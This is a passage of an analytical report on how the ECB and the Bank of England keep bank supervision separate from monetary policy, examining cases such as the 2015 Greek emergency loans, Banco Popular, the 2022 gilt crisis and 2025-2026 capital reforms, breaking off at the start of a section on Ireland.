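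The Court's second audit of ECB supervision, on how the ECB handles banks in crisis, met the same refusals in January 2018. In 2019 the Court and the ECB signed a memorandum of understanding on how auditors can see confidential supervisory documents, but it did not widen the Court's legal mandate. The Algemene Rekenkamer and its German counterpart had called such an agreement a first step and wanted the auditors' rights written into law.

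The agreement made a difference. In a 2023 audit of the ECB's supervision of credit risk, the Court found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements in proportion to banks' risks and had been slow to escalate when banks kept managing their loans badly. This looks like forbearance, at least in part. The Court did not attribute it to monetary policy, and agencies that only supervise banks have often done the same.

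The law requires the European Commission to review the system every three years, but the Commission published its first review in October 2017 and its second in April 2023. Both concluded that the system worked well overall, and neither led to a change in the separation rules.

### Emergency loans to Greek banks in 2015

In the euro area, a country's own central bank provides emergency liquidity assistance and bears the risk. The Governing Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to block or limit the loans if they interfere with the ECB's tasks. The ECB's supervisors are the main source of information on whether a large bank is solvent enough to borrow.

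In early 2015 Greece's new government was in dispute with its European lenders over the terms of its rescue. On 4 February the Governing Council stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its ordinary loans, so Greek banks turned to the Bank of Greece for emergency loans. As depositors withdrew their money, the Governing Council repeatedly raised the ceiling on the emergency loans, from about €60 billion in February to about €89 billion in late June.

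On 27 June 2015 the Greek government announced a referendum on the lenders' terms, and the other euro countries refused to extend the rescue programme. The next day the Governing Council froze the ceiling on emergency central bank lending to Greek banks. Greece then closed its banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 16 July, three days after the governments reached a deal, the Governing Council raised the ceiling by €900 million.

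The Governing Council therefore decided how much the banks could borrow, relying on the supervisors' judgement that the banks were solvent. Nouy defended that judgement in public. The supervisors knew that if they changed their minds, the emergency loans would have to stop and Greece might have to leave the euro. This very likely weighed on them, but no published document shows that it changed their assessment.

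In October 2015 an ECB health check found that the four largest Greek banks were short of €4.4 billion of capital if the economy developed as expected, and €14.4 billion in a severe downturn. This does not settle whether the banks were solvent before they closed that summer. A bank can be short of required capital and still be solvent, and the closure had itself damaged the economy.

Critics inferred from the timing of the freeze that it was meant to put pressure on Greek voters. The ECB could point out that much of the banks' collateral depended on the Greek state, which had just lost its rescue programme, and that it left €89 billion of lending in place when it could have demanded repayment. In any case, the pressure came from negotiations between governments, and there is no sign that the ECB changed euro-area interest rates to suit Greek banks or their supervisors.

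The legal reasoning is still secret. Yanis Varoufakis, Greece's finance minister until July 2015, and Fabio De Masi, then a member of the European Parliament, asked the ECB to release a legal opinion it had obtained on its powers over emergency lending. The ECB refused, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2020.

### Banco Popular in 2017

Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank with many bad property loans, ran out of cash in June 2017. The decisions came within three days.

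| Date | Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Allow the Spanish central bank to make emergency loans to Banco Popular | The Governing Council, by not objecting |
| 6 June | Declare the bank failing or likely to fail | The ECB as supervisor, on a draft from the Supervisory Board |
| 7 June | Wipe out the shareholders and sell the bank to Santander for €1 | The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, with the Commission's approval |

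The ECB treated the bank as solvent enough for emergency loans on Monday and declared it failing on Tuesday. The two decisions are compatible because they rest on different tests. Under a May 2017 agreement among euro-area central banks, a bank counts as solvent for emergency lending if it meets the minimum capital ratios or has a credible prospect of meeting them again within about six months. A bank can pass that test and still be unable to pay depositors the next day, which is enough under EU law for supervisors to declare it failing.

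The supervisors declared Banco Popular failing within about a day of its first emergency loan. If the central bank's interests had prevailed, one might have expected more loans and a later declaration. But this was an easy case. The Spanish central bank could not have lent much more anyway, because it required good collateral, and Santander was ready to buy the bank.

Supervisors may have acted too late. The Dutch and German national audit offices pointed out that the bank had previously passed its stress test, which estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession. The test may have been poor, or supervisors may have been reluctant to act, but no public evidence connects either possibility to monetary policy.

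### Capital relief and dividends in 2020

On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of Europe, the ECB eased both monetary policy and supervisory requirements. The Governing Council offered banks cheaper long-term loans and added €120 billion to its bond purchases. The supervisors allowed banks to run down some of their capital buffers and to meet part of their requirements with lower-quality capital. They estimated that this freed €120 billion of capital, which banks could use to absorb losses or support up to €1.8 trillion of lending. The Bank of England had cut interest rates and eased capital requirements together the day before.

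On 27 March the ECB recommended that banks pay no dividends until at least October, which it expected to keep about €30 billion in the banks. It later extended the recommendation, relaxed it to allow small payouts, and ended it in September 2021. The Governing Council formally issued the recommendation, but in its supervisory role and on the supervisors' proposal.

The ECB's monetary policymakers and supervisors both wanted banks to keep lending, and the ECB said so openly. The supervisors probably would have done much the same in a separate agency, although this looks like the case from the start of this report in which a central bank relaxes supervision in a slump to help monetary policy. Capital buffers exist so that banks can use them in a crisis, and supervisors with no monetary policy to help also lowered buffers in the same week. Sweden's cut its buffer for downturns to zero, and Canada's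 lowered a similar one and told banks not to raise dividends. The ECB's supervisors were also tougher on dividends than bank shareholders would have liked.

*The Great Lockdown* (2020), by Altavilla, Barbiero and other ECB economists, found that cheap central bank funding and capital relief supported lending more in combination than separately. The results show that coordination can be useful, which is a point in favour of keeping both functions in one agency. They do not show whether the supervisors eased because the rate-setters wanted them to.

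Evidence from before the pandemic is more relevant. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2020) used loan records from 15 European countries to compare banks under ECB supervision with banks under national supervision. Low interest rates tend to encourage banks to lend to very risky firms, and the study found that ECB supervision offset this without reducing more productive risk-taking. If low rates had made the ECB's supervisors more lenient, one would expect the opposite. However, the study attributed the effect to the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff. It also compared European with national supervision, so it cannot show that the internal separation made the difference.

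### Raising rates during the bank failures of March 2023

The closest thing to a test of financial dominance came in March 2023. Euro-area inflation was 8.5%, and in February the Governing Council had said it intended to raise rates by half a percentage point at its next meeting. On 10 March Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds, much as in the worked example. Within days, depositors were pulling their money out of Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank.

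On 16 March the Governing Council raised rates by half a point anyway, taking its deposit rate to 3%. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said there was no trade-off between stable prices and financial stability, because the ECB had other tools for supplying banks with cash. In explaining the decision, the Council described euro-area banks as resilient, with strong capital and liquidity. That assessment covered the whole sector, and rate-setters may reasonably use supervisory knowledge of that kind.

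The supervisors' figures later supported it. In July 2023 the ECB published an estimate that large euro-area banks had about €73 billion of unrealised losses, after allowing for hedges, on bonds carried at their original value. These losses were a small fraction of the banks' equity.

The Governing Council became more cautious. In March 2023 it gave no guidance about its next move, and from May it raised rates by only a quarter of a point at a time, until the deposit rate reached 4% in September. This caution may have reflected concern for the banks, but it may also have reflected the outlook for inflation, since nervous banks lend less, which reduces the need for higher rates. Goodhart and Schoenmaker argued in the 1990s that taking account of trouble at banks may just be better forecasting.

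The ECB's actions in March 2023 are good evidence that a banking scare abroad did not stop it from fighting inflation. But higher rates were then raising most euro-area banks' profits, so monetary policy and bank supervision conflicted little. The ECB has not yet had to raise rates while rate increases were causing large banks it supervises to fail.

### The simplification task force

The next challenge to the separation came from inside the ECB. In March 2025 the Governing Council set up a High-Level Task Force on Simplification to propose simpler banking rules. Governments and the European Commission had begun to worry that complicated rules were holding back European banks.

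Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, chaired the task force. According to the ECB, the other members were the central bank governors of Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Italy, and Sharon Donnery of the Supervisory Board. Six of the seven therefore sat on the Governing Council, and only Donnery came from the supervisory side. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, was not a member.

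*It's Complicated*, a May 2025 post on the newsletter ECB Watch, argued that the ECB's leaders appeared to be taking control of the debate on regulation from the supervisors. The supervisors had firmly opposed looser rules, while Lagarde had sounded keener on growth. The task force answered to de Guindos, so its staff would probably come from the financial stability department. Three of the governors reported to be joining it had already written to the Commission calling for simpler regulation. The Governing Council, which does not include Buch, would approve its results.

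The reply is that advising on legislation is separate from supervising banks. The EU treaty has always given the ECB a role in advising on financial laws, and the Governing Council adopts the ECB's formal opinions. The separation principle governs how the ECB supervises banks under existing law, and anyone may hold a view on what the law should be. The task force could only make recommendations to the EU's lawmakers, as *It's Complicated* itself acknowledged.

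The outcome also suggests that the supervisors were not excluded. In an April 2025 speech, Donnery said that any reform should really simplify the rules, preserve banks' resilience and bring European markets closer together. The task force's report, *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (ECB, 2025), included resilience and integration among its guiding principles and did not propose a general cut in capital. Governors may already have held these views, however. The supervisors also ran their own programme to simplify day-to-day supervision, which the Governing Council welcomed.

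The reply is convincing as a matter of law but less so as a description of influence, because supervisors apply the resulting rules and some of the recommendations concerned supervision directly. One would relax the legal requirement to review banks' internal risk models every three years. The reply is weakest for recommendation 8, which would give the Governing Council a continuing role.

### A view over total bank capital

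Several authorities decide how much capital a euro-area bank must hold, and nobody is responsible for adding up the total. For example, a national authority worried about property loans might impose a buffer of 1% on all banks in its country, while the ECB's supervisors, worried about the same loans at one bank, add 0.5% to that bank's own requirement. Both decisions may be sensible, but the bank may then be holding capital twice against the same risk. Other risks may not be covered by any authority.

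Recommendation 8 in the ECB report would give that job to the Governing Council for the whole banking union. The Council would do it through the Macroprudential Forum, where it and the Supervisory Board already discuss matters that concern them both. The Forum would first hear from the Single Resolution Board and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. It would then use common methods and stress tests to judge whether total requirements were adequate.

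The ECB promised that this would fully respect the separation principle. The Forum would not discuss decisions about individual banks. National authorities would still set their buffers, the ECB could still add to them, and its supervisory powers would not change.

There is a good case for such a body, because authorities that set capital separately can undo or duplicate each other's work, as in the models described earlier, and a discussion that includes supervisors is better than none.

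But the Governing Council also sets interest rates, and capital requirements affect lending in a similar way. In a slump with rates already near zero, governors who wanted more lending might easily conclude that banks were holding too much capital. They could not order the supervisors to lower any bank's requirement, but the supervisors would know the governors' view when they drafted their next capital decisions, and would have one more reason to soften the drafts before the governors saw them.

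The task force left unresolved how the Governing Council's conclusions would be put into effect and how to deal with EU countries outside the banking union. If supervisors had to follow the conclusions, the Governing Council would be steering supervision, possibly for monetary policy reasons, but if everyone could ignore them, the overlaps would probably remain. A middle course would be to publish the assessment and require each authority to explain any departure from it. Outsiders could then at least see what the governors had asked for, but the recommendation does not require publication.

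### What the Commission did with the idea

The Governing Council endorsed the recommendations in December 2025 and repeated this one in April 2026, in its answer to a Commission consultation on the competitiveness of banks. The Eurosystem (2026), made up of the ECB and the euro countries' central banks, again proposed using the Macroprudential Forum and again said this would keep the separation intact. The ECB (2026) included the overall view of capital in a short list of changes it wanted to EU banking rules.

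Buch publicly backed the wider package but did not specifically endorse this part of it. In the press release, which Disruption Banking (2026) reprinted as *ECB Governing Council urges Single Market boost to strengthen bank competitiveness*, she supported integrating banking markets more closely, with safeguards for financial stability.

In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), published on 17 July, the European Commission agreed that nobody has an overview of how the various requirements add up. It promised to propose stronger coordination between the authorities, without putting the Governing Council in charge. It also said it would consider asking the ESRB and the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, to report regularly on whether capital requirements are adequate.

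Reports from those two bodies would keep the task further from the people who set interest rates, but not completely separate from them, because the ECB's president chairs the ESRB and national central bank governors sit on its board.

The European Commission also wants supervisors to avoid a "zero risk tolerance culture" that could discourage lending. It plans regular discussions with the ECB's supervisors about how their work affects the single market. In November it held a first dialogue on the competitiveness of banks, which stressed better risk culture and cooperation among EU authorities, according to its *Summary of the first dialogue* (2026). The ECB's separation rules protect supervisors from monetary policy, but they offer less protection from outside pressure to promote economic growth. Against that pressure, supervisors would have to rely on their general legal independence and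 their duty to put the safety of banks first.

The rules have not changed so far. Roux (2026), in *EU Commission cautiously frames sensitive debate on banking reforms*, judged that the July report left the Commission's options open. John Berrigan (2026), the Commission's senior official for financial services, wrote that the Commission would present its legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027, after a public call for feedback. On 30 November 2026, Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner in charge, argued in International Banker's *Europe's Banking Future* (2026) that reforms of capital rules, resolution and supervision must come as one package. The European Parliament and national governments will then have to decide whether to make anyone responsible for judging total bank capital and, if so, whether it should be the people who set interest rates.

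## The Bank of England: from a separate subsidiary to a separate committee

The Bank of England has tried two ways of separating banking supervision from monetary policy. From 2013 its supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), was a subsidiary company with its own board. Since 1 March 2017 the PRA has been the Bank itself, acting only through the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC). No treaty prevented Parliament from giving this committee the final say, so its decisions do not go to the rate-setters for approval. The ECB's supervisory decisions do, under the non-objection procedure. But three of the Bank's rate-setters also sit on the PRC, including the Governor, who chairs it.

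### The subsidiary company

Until 1998 the Bank of England supervised Britain's banks. The government then gave the job to a new agency, the Financial Services Authority. In the 2008 crisis the Treasury, the Bank and the Authority shared responsibility for financial stability but coordinated poorly. The Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the Authority, and in April 2013 the PRA took over the prudential supervision of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Another new body, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), became responsible for how firms treat their customers.

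The PRA was less separate than its legal form implied. Harriett Baldwin, the Treasury minister who defended the later reform in committee, described the arrangement in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords] (Third sitting)* (2016). The Bank owned the whole company, employed its staff and appointed its outside directors, subject to the Treasury's approval. Those directors had to outnumber the rest of the board by only one. The Governor of the Bank chaired the board, and the PRA's chief executive was a deputy governor.

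Still, as a company, the PRA had some independence that a department lacks. Its directors owed legal duties to the PRA, not to the Bank as a whole, and its board had a say in the PRA's computers, recruitment and terms of employment.

### The argument in Parliament

Baldwin argued that the change would raise the status of supervision. A PRC with the same legal standing as the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, would show staff and the public that the Bank did more than set rates. The Bank had told ministers that closer integration was already making PRA staff feel part of its mission and giving them a wider choice of careers. The new structure would also be easier to understand and would save time. Mark Carney, then the Governor, had told MPs that the board's members spent some of their time on their duties as company directors. Baldwin said the PRC could leave IT and staff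 terms to the wider Bank and concentrate on supervision.

The Labour opposition wanted to remove the clause, and Labour's spokesman, Richard Burgon, called the change a demotion. The PRA was separately liable for its actions, and Burgon thought Parliament could not hold a committee inside a much larger body to account in the same way. He cited Lord Tunnicliffe, who had argued in the House of Lords that company law kept the PRA at arm's length from the Bank's other committees. Burgon also expected more groupthink if the same senior people discussed everything, and he knew of no evidence that the change would improve supervision.

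Members of the Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank on behalf of the House of Commons, were more worried about the people than about the legal form. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired it, pointed out that the Governor would chair both the PRC and the committee responsible for the whole financial system. Steve Baker warned that the structure depended heavily on the Governor's ability to act independently in each role. George Kerevan asked whether it was a conflict for the PRC to report on its own independence from the Bank. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA and is now Governor, answered that officials had to be clear about which role they were acting in.

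The objection about legal form was the weaker one, because the Bank already controlled the company. The reform even made supervisors more independent of the Bank in one respect, because the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) now appoints most of the outside members, whereas the Bank used to appoint the outside directors. But this change also gave the government more influence over supervision, and the reform took away the PRA's control over the services it depends on.

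### Who sits on which committee

The law now states that the PRA "is the Bank of England". According to the text in Better Regulation's *Bank to act as Prudential Regulation Authority*, the Bank can exercise its supervisory powers only through the PRC. Elsewhere in the act, "the Bank of England" normally does not include the Bank acting as the PRA. A Governor therefore cannot use the Bank's general powers to take a supervisory decision.

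The PRC is one of three statutory committees. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets interest rates, and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is in charge of macroprudential policy. Each committee has its own objectives and outside members, but the Bank's most senior officials sit on more than one.

| Member | MPC | FPC | PRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Deputy governor for financial stability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
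| Deputy governor for markets, banking and resolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deputy governor for prudential regulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deputy governor for monetary policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chief executive of the FCA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside members appointed by the Chancellor | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The Governor appoints the PRC's twelfth member with the Chancellor's approval. In 2017 Carney chose Ben Broadbent, the deputy governor for monetary policy. Carney said in the Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Committee replaces PRA Board* (2017) that this would bring "macroeconomic and microprudential perspectives even closer together". The ECB, by contrast, bars its four representatives on its Supervisory Board from duties directly related to monetary policy. In June 2026 Andrea Enria, a former chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, held the PRC seat, which reduced the number of rate-setters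 on the PRC from four to three. The membership rules would allow a future Governor to give the seat back to the deputy governor for monetary policy.

Seven of the PRC's 12 members, counting the head of the FCA, do not work for the Bank. They could outvote a Governor who wanted to spare a weak bank to help monetary policy, but they rely largely on officials to tell them what is happening inside a bank. Supervision can also influence monetary policy, because a Governor who learns at the PRC that a large bank is close to failing cannot forget it when voting on interest rates. British law relies on separate objectives and committees to deal with this, and has nothing like the ECB's explicit rule that neither function may determine the other.

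The FPC can also overrule the supervisors on some matters. It can direct the PRA to use certain macroprudential tools, such as limits on risky mortgage lending, and can recommend other action, but it cannot give orders about a named bank. The PRC acknowledges in the Prudential Regulation Authority's annual report (2026) that FPC decisions sometimes constrain its own. The two committees meet separately except on matters of mutual interest. The FPC has the final say over macroprudential policy in Britain, whereas the rate-setters have it at the ECB. However, four of the FPC's 12 voting members also set interest rates.

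### Buying bonds while raising rates

The hardest test of the committee structure came in autumn 2022. On 22 September, with inflation close to 10%, the MPC announced that it was raising interest rates by half a percentage point, to 2.25%, and would reduce the Bank's holdings of gilts (UK government bonds) by £80 billion over a year. The plan included selling gilts, which tends to push up long-term interest rates.

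The next day the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days, so their prices fell steeply. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment funds, which had bought gilts partly with borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts and has borrowed £50. If prices fall by 20%, its gilts are worth £80 and, after subtracting the debt, it has £30 of its own money. To bring its debt back to half its assets, it must sell £20 of gilts or ask the pension schemes for cash. Many funds sold at once, which lowered prices further and forced more sales.

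On 28 September the Bank said it would buy long-dated gilts until 14 October, at first up to £5 billion a day. It bought £19.3 billion in total. It also postponed the first sales under the MPC's plan by about a month. The Bank was now buying in the same market where its rate-setters had announced sales six days earlier.

The FPC recommended action because the forced selling threatened financial stability, and the Bank's executives carried it out, with the Treasury covering any losses. The executives briefed the MPC beforehand, but the MPC did not make the decision, and its £80 billion target stayed in place. On 3 November the MPC raised rates by three-quarters of a point, to 3%. By mid-January the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought in the emergency.

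At the time, people could reasonably suspect that the Bank was starting to finance the government or giving up on inflation. The separate committees gave the Bank a good answer, because it could point to a different body with a different objective. It had also set a fixed end date, which it kept even though pension funds asked for longer. The November rate rise and the quick resale are good evidence that concern for financial stability did not take over monetary policy.

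The test is less informative about the officials who served on both committees. The Governor and three deputies sat on both the MPC and the FPC, so four of the nine people who had voted on the gilt sales also belonged to the committee that recommended buying. They may have kept the two purposes apart, or the purposes may have been easy to reconcile because £19.3 billion of purchases over 13 working days was unlikely to change the path of inflation. A longer crisis would have made it harder to tell emergency purchases from monetary easing.

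The PRA had only a small part in this episode. Other regulators oversaw the pension schemes and the fund managers, and many of the funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg. The gilt purchases therefore tested the boundary between monetary policy and market stability more than the boundary between monetary policy and bank supervision.

### The wall around resolution

The Bank is also Britain's resolution authority. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires it to keep its resolution work "operationally independent" of its work as the PRA and to publish an account of how it does so.

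The Bank of England's *Statement on operational independence of the resolution and supervision functions* (January 2021) describes the current arrangement. A Resolution Directorate has its own staff, who report to an executive director for resolution. The executive director reports to the deputy governor for markets and banking, who reports to the Governor. Two committees with members from across the Bank and the PRA only advise. The executive director and the deputy governor make the decisions, except the most important ones, which go to the Governor. The directorate and the PRA share information regularly, because a plan for resolving a bank is of little use without the supervisors' knowledge of that bank.

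Four conditions must hold before the Bank can put a bank it supervises into resolution. The Bank of England's evaluation of its resolution work (2018) sets out who judges each one.

| Condition | Who decides | Who gives a view first |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is failing or likely to fail | The PRA, through the PRC | The Bank as resolution authority |
| No other action is reasonably likely to save it | The Bank as resolution authority | The Treasury, the PRA and the FCA |
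| Resolution is necessary in the public interest | The Bank as resolution authority | The Treasury, the PRA and the FCA |
| Ordinary bank insolvency would not meet the aims as well | The Bank as resolution authority | The Treasury, the PRA and the FCA |

In the 2021 statement, the Bank says its arrangements ensure that those who take resolution decisions are separate from the PRA. This is true of the executive director and the directorate's staff, but it is hard to see how it is true of the deputy governor in charge of resolution, now Sir Dave Ramsden, who is a member of the PRC, or of the Governor, who chairs it. Both can vote on the first condition as supervisors and then, for the resolution authority, decide the other three or advise on them.

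The Bank can reply that the law requires only operational independence, and that Parliament gave this deputy governor a seat on the PRC. The overlap may also help. The main danger is that supervisors declare a failure too late. An official who will have to deal with the failed bank has a reason to press for an early decision, while the bank still has assets worth selling.

That reply does not address a third interest, the Bank's balance sheet, which the same deputy governor oversees and which includes loans to commercial banks. So one person is responsible for lending to a weak bank and for closing it, and also votes on whether it has failed. In 2018 the deputy governor for financial stability was still responsible for resolution, so the later move brought it closer to the part of the Bank that lends.

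The 2018 evaluation came from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the chair of the Court of Directors, the Bank's board. It found that the separation "has been implemented effectively and appropriately", and the Bank repeated those words in its 2021 statement. The evaluators were insiders, but outside advisers helped them, including Patrick Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank. They left out live cases, so they judged only the design and its everyday use.

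Most of the problems the evaluators found came from too little cooperation. Many members of the resolution committees seldom attended, some were unclear about their role, and some saw little challenge from their colleagues. Staff elsewhere in the Bank complained that they had too little chance to comment before decisions were made. Supervisors of British banks gave fairly little attention to whether those banks could fail in an orderly way. The two sides had also disagreed over how much loss-absorbing debt and capital medium-sized banks should hold. A high requirement would have made it harder for these banks to compete with large ones, and the PRA has a duty to support competition. The evaluators thought some of this tension was healthy. The separation evidently affected how staff worked, and it sometimes kept useful knowledge from the people who needed it.

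### Silicon Valley Bank UK

The Bank used the resolution process in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank UK, the British subsidiary of the American bank. Its depositors, mainly technology companies, began to withdraw their money as the parent collapsed. On the evening of Friday 10 March, the Bank announced it intended to ask a court to put the subsidiary into insolvency. It said the subsidiary had a limited presence in Britain and no critical functions. In an insolvency, most depositors would have received at most £85,000 quickly and waited for the rest.

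Technology firms warned that they would not be able to pay their staff. By Monday morning the Bank had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary, which held about £6.7 billion in deposits, to HSBC for £1, with no loss to depositors or taxpayers.

The supervisors accepted that the bank was failing within about a day of the run becoming serious, and they did not protect it from closure. But this was an easy case, like Banco Popular. The trouble came from the parent, so admitting the failure did not embarrass the British supervisors much, and a strong buyer was available.

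On Friday the Bank considered insolvency good enough, but on Monday it judged that resolution was in the public interest and would work better. The arrival of a buyer can explain the change, since insolvency looks much worse once a sale is possible. Ministers were also publicly committed to finding a solution for the technology sector, and the resolution rules required the Bank to consult them. If anyone outside the resolution team affected the outcome, it was more likely the government than the PRA.

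The episode also did not stop the MPC from raising interest rates by a quarter of a point, to 4.25%, on 23 March, after the FPC had briefed it that British banks were resilient. The Bank disclosed that briefing in the published minutes. The PRA later set clearer expectations for how the British branches of foreign banks book their business and report their liquidity, a change it attributed partly to lessons from this failure.

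### Pressure for growth

The government has more ways to influence the PRA than the rate-setters do. Since 2023 the PRA has had a secondary objective to support the competitiveness and growth of the British economy, as far as is reasonably possible and in line with international standards. Its main objective is still the safety and soundness of firms. The Treasury also sends the PRC a remit letter setting out the economic policy the committee should take into account. In its reply to the letter of November 2024, the PRA stressed its commitment to sustainable growth and responsible risk-taking.

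Before the new objective became law, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff warned in *Banking Supervision and Issues in Financial Stability* (2022) that concern for competitiveness had conflicted with financial stability in the run-up to the 2008 crisis, in Britain and other countries. Their first recommendation was to keep safety as the PRA's overriding objective and set up a process for cases where it conflicted with other aims. That year the PRA also agreed with MPs that weakening standards to gain competitiveness in the short term would not produce lasting growth, according to LexBlog's *Responses to House of Commons Treasury Committee report* (2022).

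Capital requirements for banks have since become looser. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for the capital that the banking system needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. In July 2026 it proposed wider reforms while warning that several threats might hit the economy at once. Asked about the timing, Bailey called the changes "targeted" and "appropriate" (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

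On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, wrote to Bailey. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), Healey asked for the reforms "as quickly as possible" and expected the next stage of the review to produce more, particularly by removing overlaps in the capital that banks hold against domestic loans. The FPC announced on 26 November that it had completed the review. According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the FPC's proposals would lower large banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly equity, by about half a percentage point in normal times, to the 13% benchmark. The PRA will also consider lowering minimum requirements for domestic lending.

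The case that officials gave in to pressure rests largely on timing. The Chancellor had asked for faster reform and less overlap only four weeks before the proposals came out. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day as the proposals, described a growing risk that several weaknesses would cause trouble together. A cautious regulator would normally let banks reduce their capital when risks are low, or after losses have occurred.

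But the letter cannot have started the process, since the FPC had lowered its benchmark ten months earlier and set out the main reforms in July. British banks had passed a severe stress test in 2025. The FPC also warned that going much further would endanger financial stability and growth, even though the Chancellor was hoping for more proposals. Growth is also a legitimate aim for the FPC, which must by law support the government's economic policy as long as this is compatible with stability. The evidence is about equally consistent with officials changing their minds on the merits and with officials yielding to pressure.

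Monetary policy is unlikely to explain the lower capital requirements. Higher energy prices were adding to inflation in November 2026, and investors expected higher interest rates. Lower capital requirements encourage lending, which makes it harder to bring inflation down. Rate-setters who wanted to use supervision to help control inflation would have asked for higher requirements.

The government's borrowing also gives the Treasury a financial interest in the FPC's reforms. They cover the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, whatever the risk of its assets. A looser limit makes it cheaper for banks to hold and trade government bonds (gilts). The benefit may be small, however. Alexander (2026), in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation*, reported that an industry panel thought the gilt market would need other help as government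 debt rises.

The PRA's leadership has also taken up the growth agenda. Katharine Braddick, who became chief executive in July 2026 after four years at Barclays, named resilience, growth, innovation and transparency as the PRA's priorities for the next ten years. *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) describes plans by the PRA and the FCA to stop requiring firms to certify around 139,000 staff below senior level every year. This and other changes to the rules on managers should save firms an estimated £2 billion over ten years. Braddick also said regulation is rarely the decisive factor in growth.

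The PRC's structure offers little protection against this kind of pressure. Its seven outside members make supervision independent of the Bank by acting as a check on the Governor, but the Chancellor, who wants lighter rules, appoints six of them, and the seventh runs another regulator with its own growth objective. Their fixed terms help, and the PRC may decline to follow the recommendations in a remit letter.

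### The PRC's verdict on itself

Every year the PRC must tell the Chancellor whether the PRA has enough resources and how independent it is of the Bank's other functions. Kerevan questioned this arrangement in 2016. For the year to February 2026, the PRC concluded that the PRA had adequate resources and had acted "with appropriate independence from the Bank".

The PRC's evidence was a description of its safeguards: its structural separation from the MPC and the FPC, its different outside members, its handling of conflicts of interest, the published arrangements for resolution and the rules on money. The PRC said that these had operated effectively but gave no example of a disagreement with the MPC or the Bank's executives, or of a request that supervisors had refused. "Appropriate" is also a flexible standard, since a committee that includes three rate-setters can decide for itself how much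 independence is appropriate. The finding may well be correct, but a reader outside the Bank cannot check it.

The funding rules are the strongest evidence. Fees from regulated firms fund the whole PRA, and the Bank may spend them only on the PRA's functions. The PRA also pays the Bank for its share of central services such as technology, finance and personnel. The Bank's external auditors check that these charges are fair, so the Bank would struggle to use supervisory fees to pay for monetary policy.

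But the rules do not prevent the Bank from keeping the PRA small. The PRC adopts the PRA's budget with the approval of the Court of Directors and within a framework the Bank sets. In 2025/26 the PRA cut 55 budgeted posts, or 4%, which implies it had roughly 1,400 before. The PRC linked the tighter budget to the Bank's decision to shift spending towards long-term investment. The PRA could have raised more money from firms during the year, so the limit came from the Bank's plans, not a lack of income.

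Technology is a similar problem. The Bank is replacing obsolete systems across the institution, and the PRC expects the order and pace of that work to keep limiting how fast the PRA can carry out some of its projects, including better use of data. In 2016 Baldwin presented handing IT over to the wider Bank as a way to free the committee's time. The PRC now has fewer IT decisions to make, but it has to wait for decisions made elsewhere in the Bank.

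The IMF was less comfortable with the PRA's resources than the PRC was. Its 2022 review called the supervisory framework sound but resources stretched, and recommended more staff time for detailed checks on individual banks. The review predates the 2025/26 cut, so it can't show that the cut was a mistake, but it is a reason to want someone other than the PRC to judge whether the PRA can still do its job.

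On other matters the outside reviews were favourable. The IMF (2022) considered that Britain's macroprudential framework had proved effective, and the IMF's *Select Issues in Financial Safety Net Arrangements and Financial Crisis Preparedness* called its resolution arrangements sound. IMF teams come from outside Britain and can compare it with other countries, so their praise carries more weight than the Bank's own. However, a framework can work well as a whole even if a Governor occasionally lets one job influence another. The Treasury Committee's 2022 inquiry dealt with independence from ministers and industry, and the Independent Evaluation Office looked at the boundary between supervision and resolution.

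The PRC's annual statement is therefore the most regular evidence available about the boundary between supervision and monetary policy. It would be more convincing if an outside reviewer, or at least the Independent Evaluation Office, could compare the minutes of the PRC and the MPC and report whether the members who sit on both had argued in line with each committee's objective.

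## Ireland, 2003 to 2010: a regulator with its own board inside the central bank

From 2003 to 2010, Ireland's Financial Regulator was part of the central bank but had its own chair, chief executive and board. The central bank's governor did not sit on that board, whereas the Governor of the Bank of England chairs Britain's banking supervisor. During those years Irish banks made property loans that nearly destroyed them and cost the state tens of billions of euros. Official inquiries blamed this mainly on timid supervision, but the structure also made it easy for the regulator and the rest of the central bank to assume that the other was dealing with the danger.

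The ECB had set Ireland's interest rates since the country joined the euro in 1999, so the Irish structure separated the supervision of individual banks from responsibility for the stability of the whole financial system. It provides almost no evidence on whether rate-setters would interfere with supervisors, but a good deal of evidence on what can go wrong when two parts of one institution need to act together.

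### A compromise with three decision-makers

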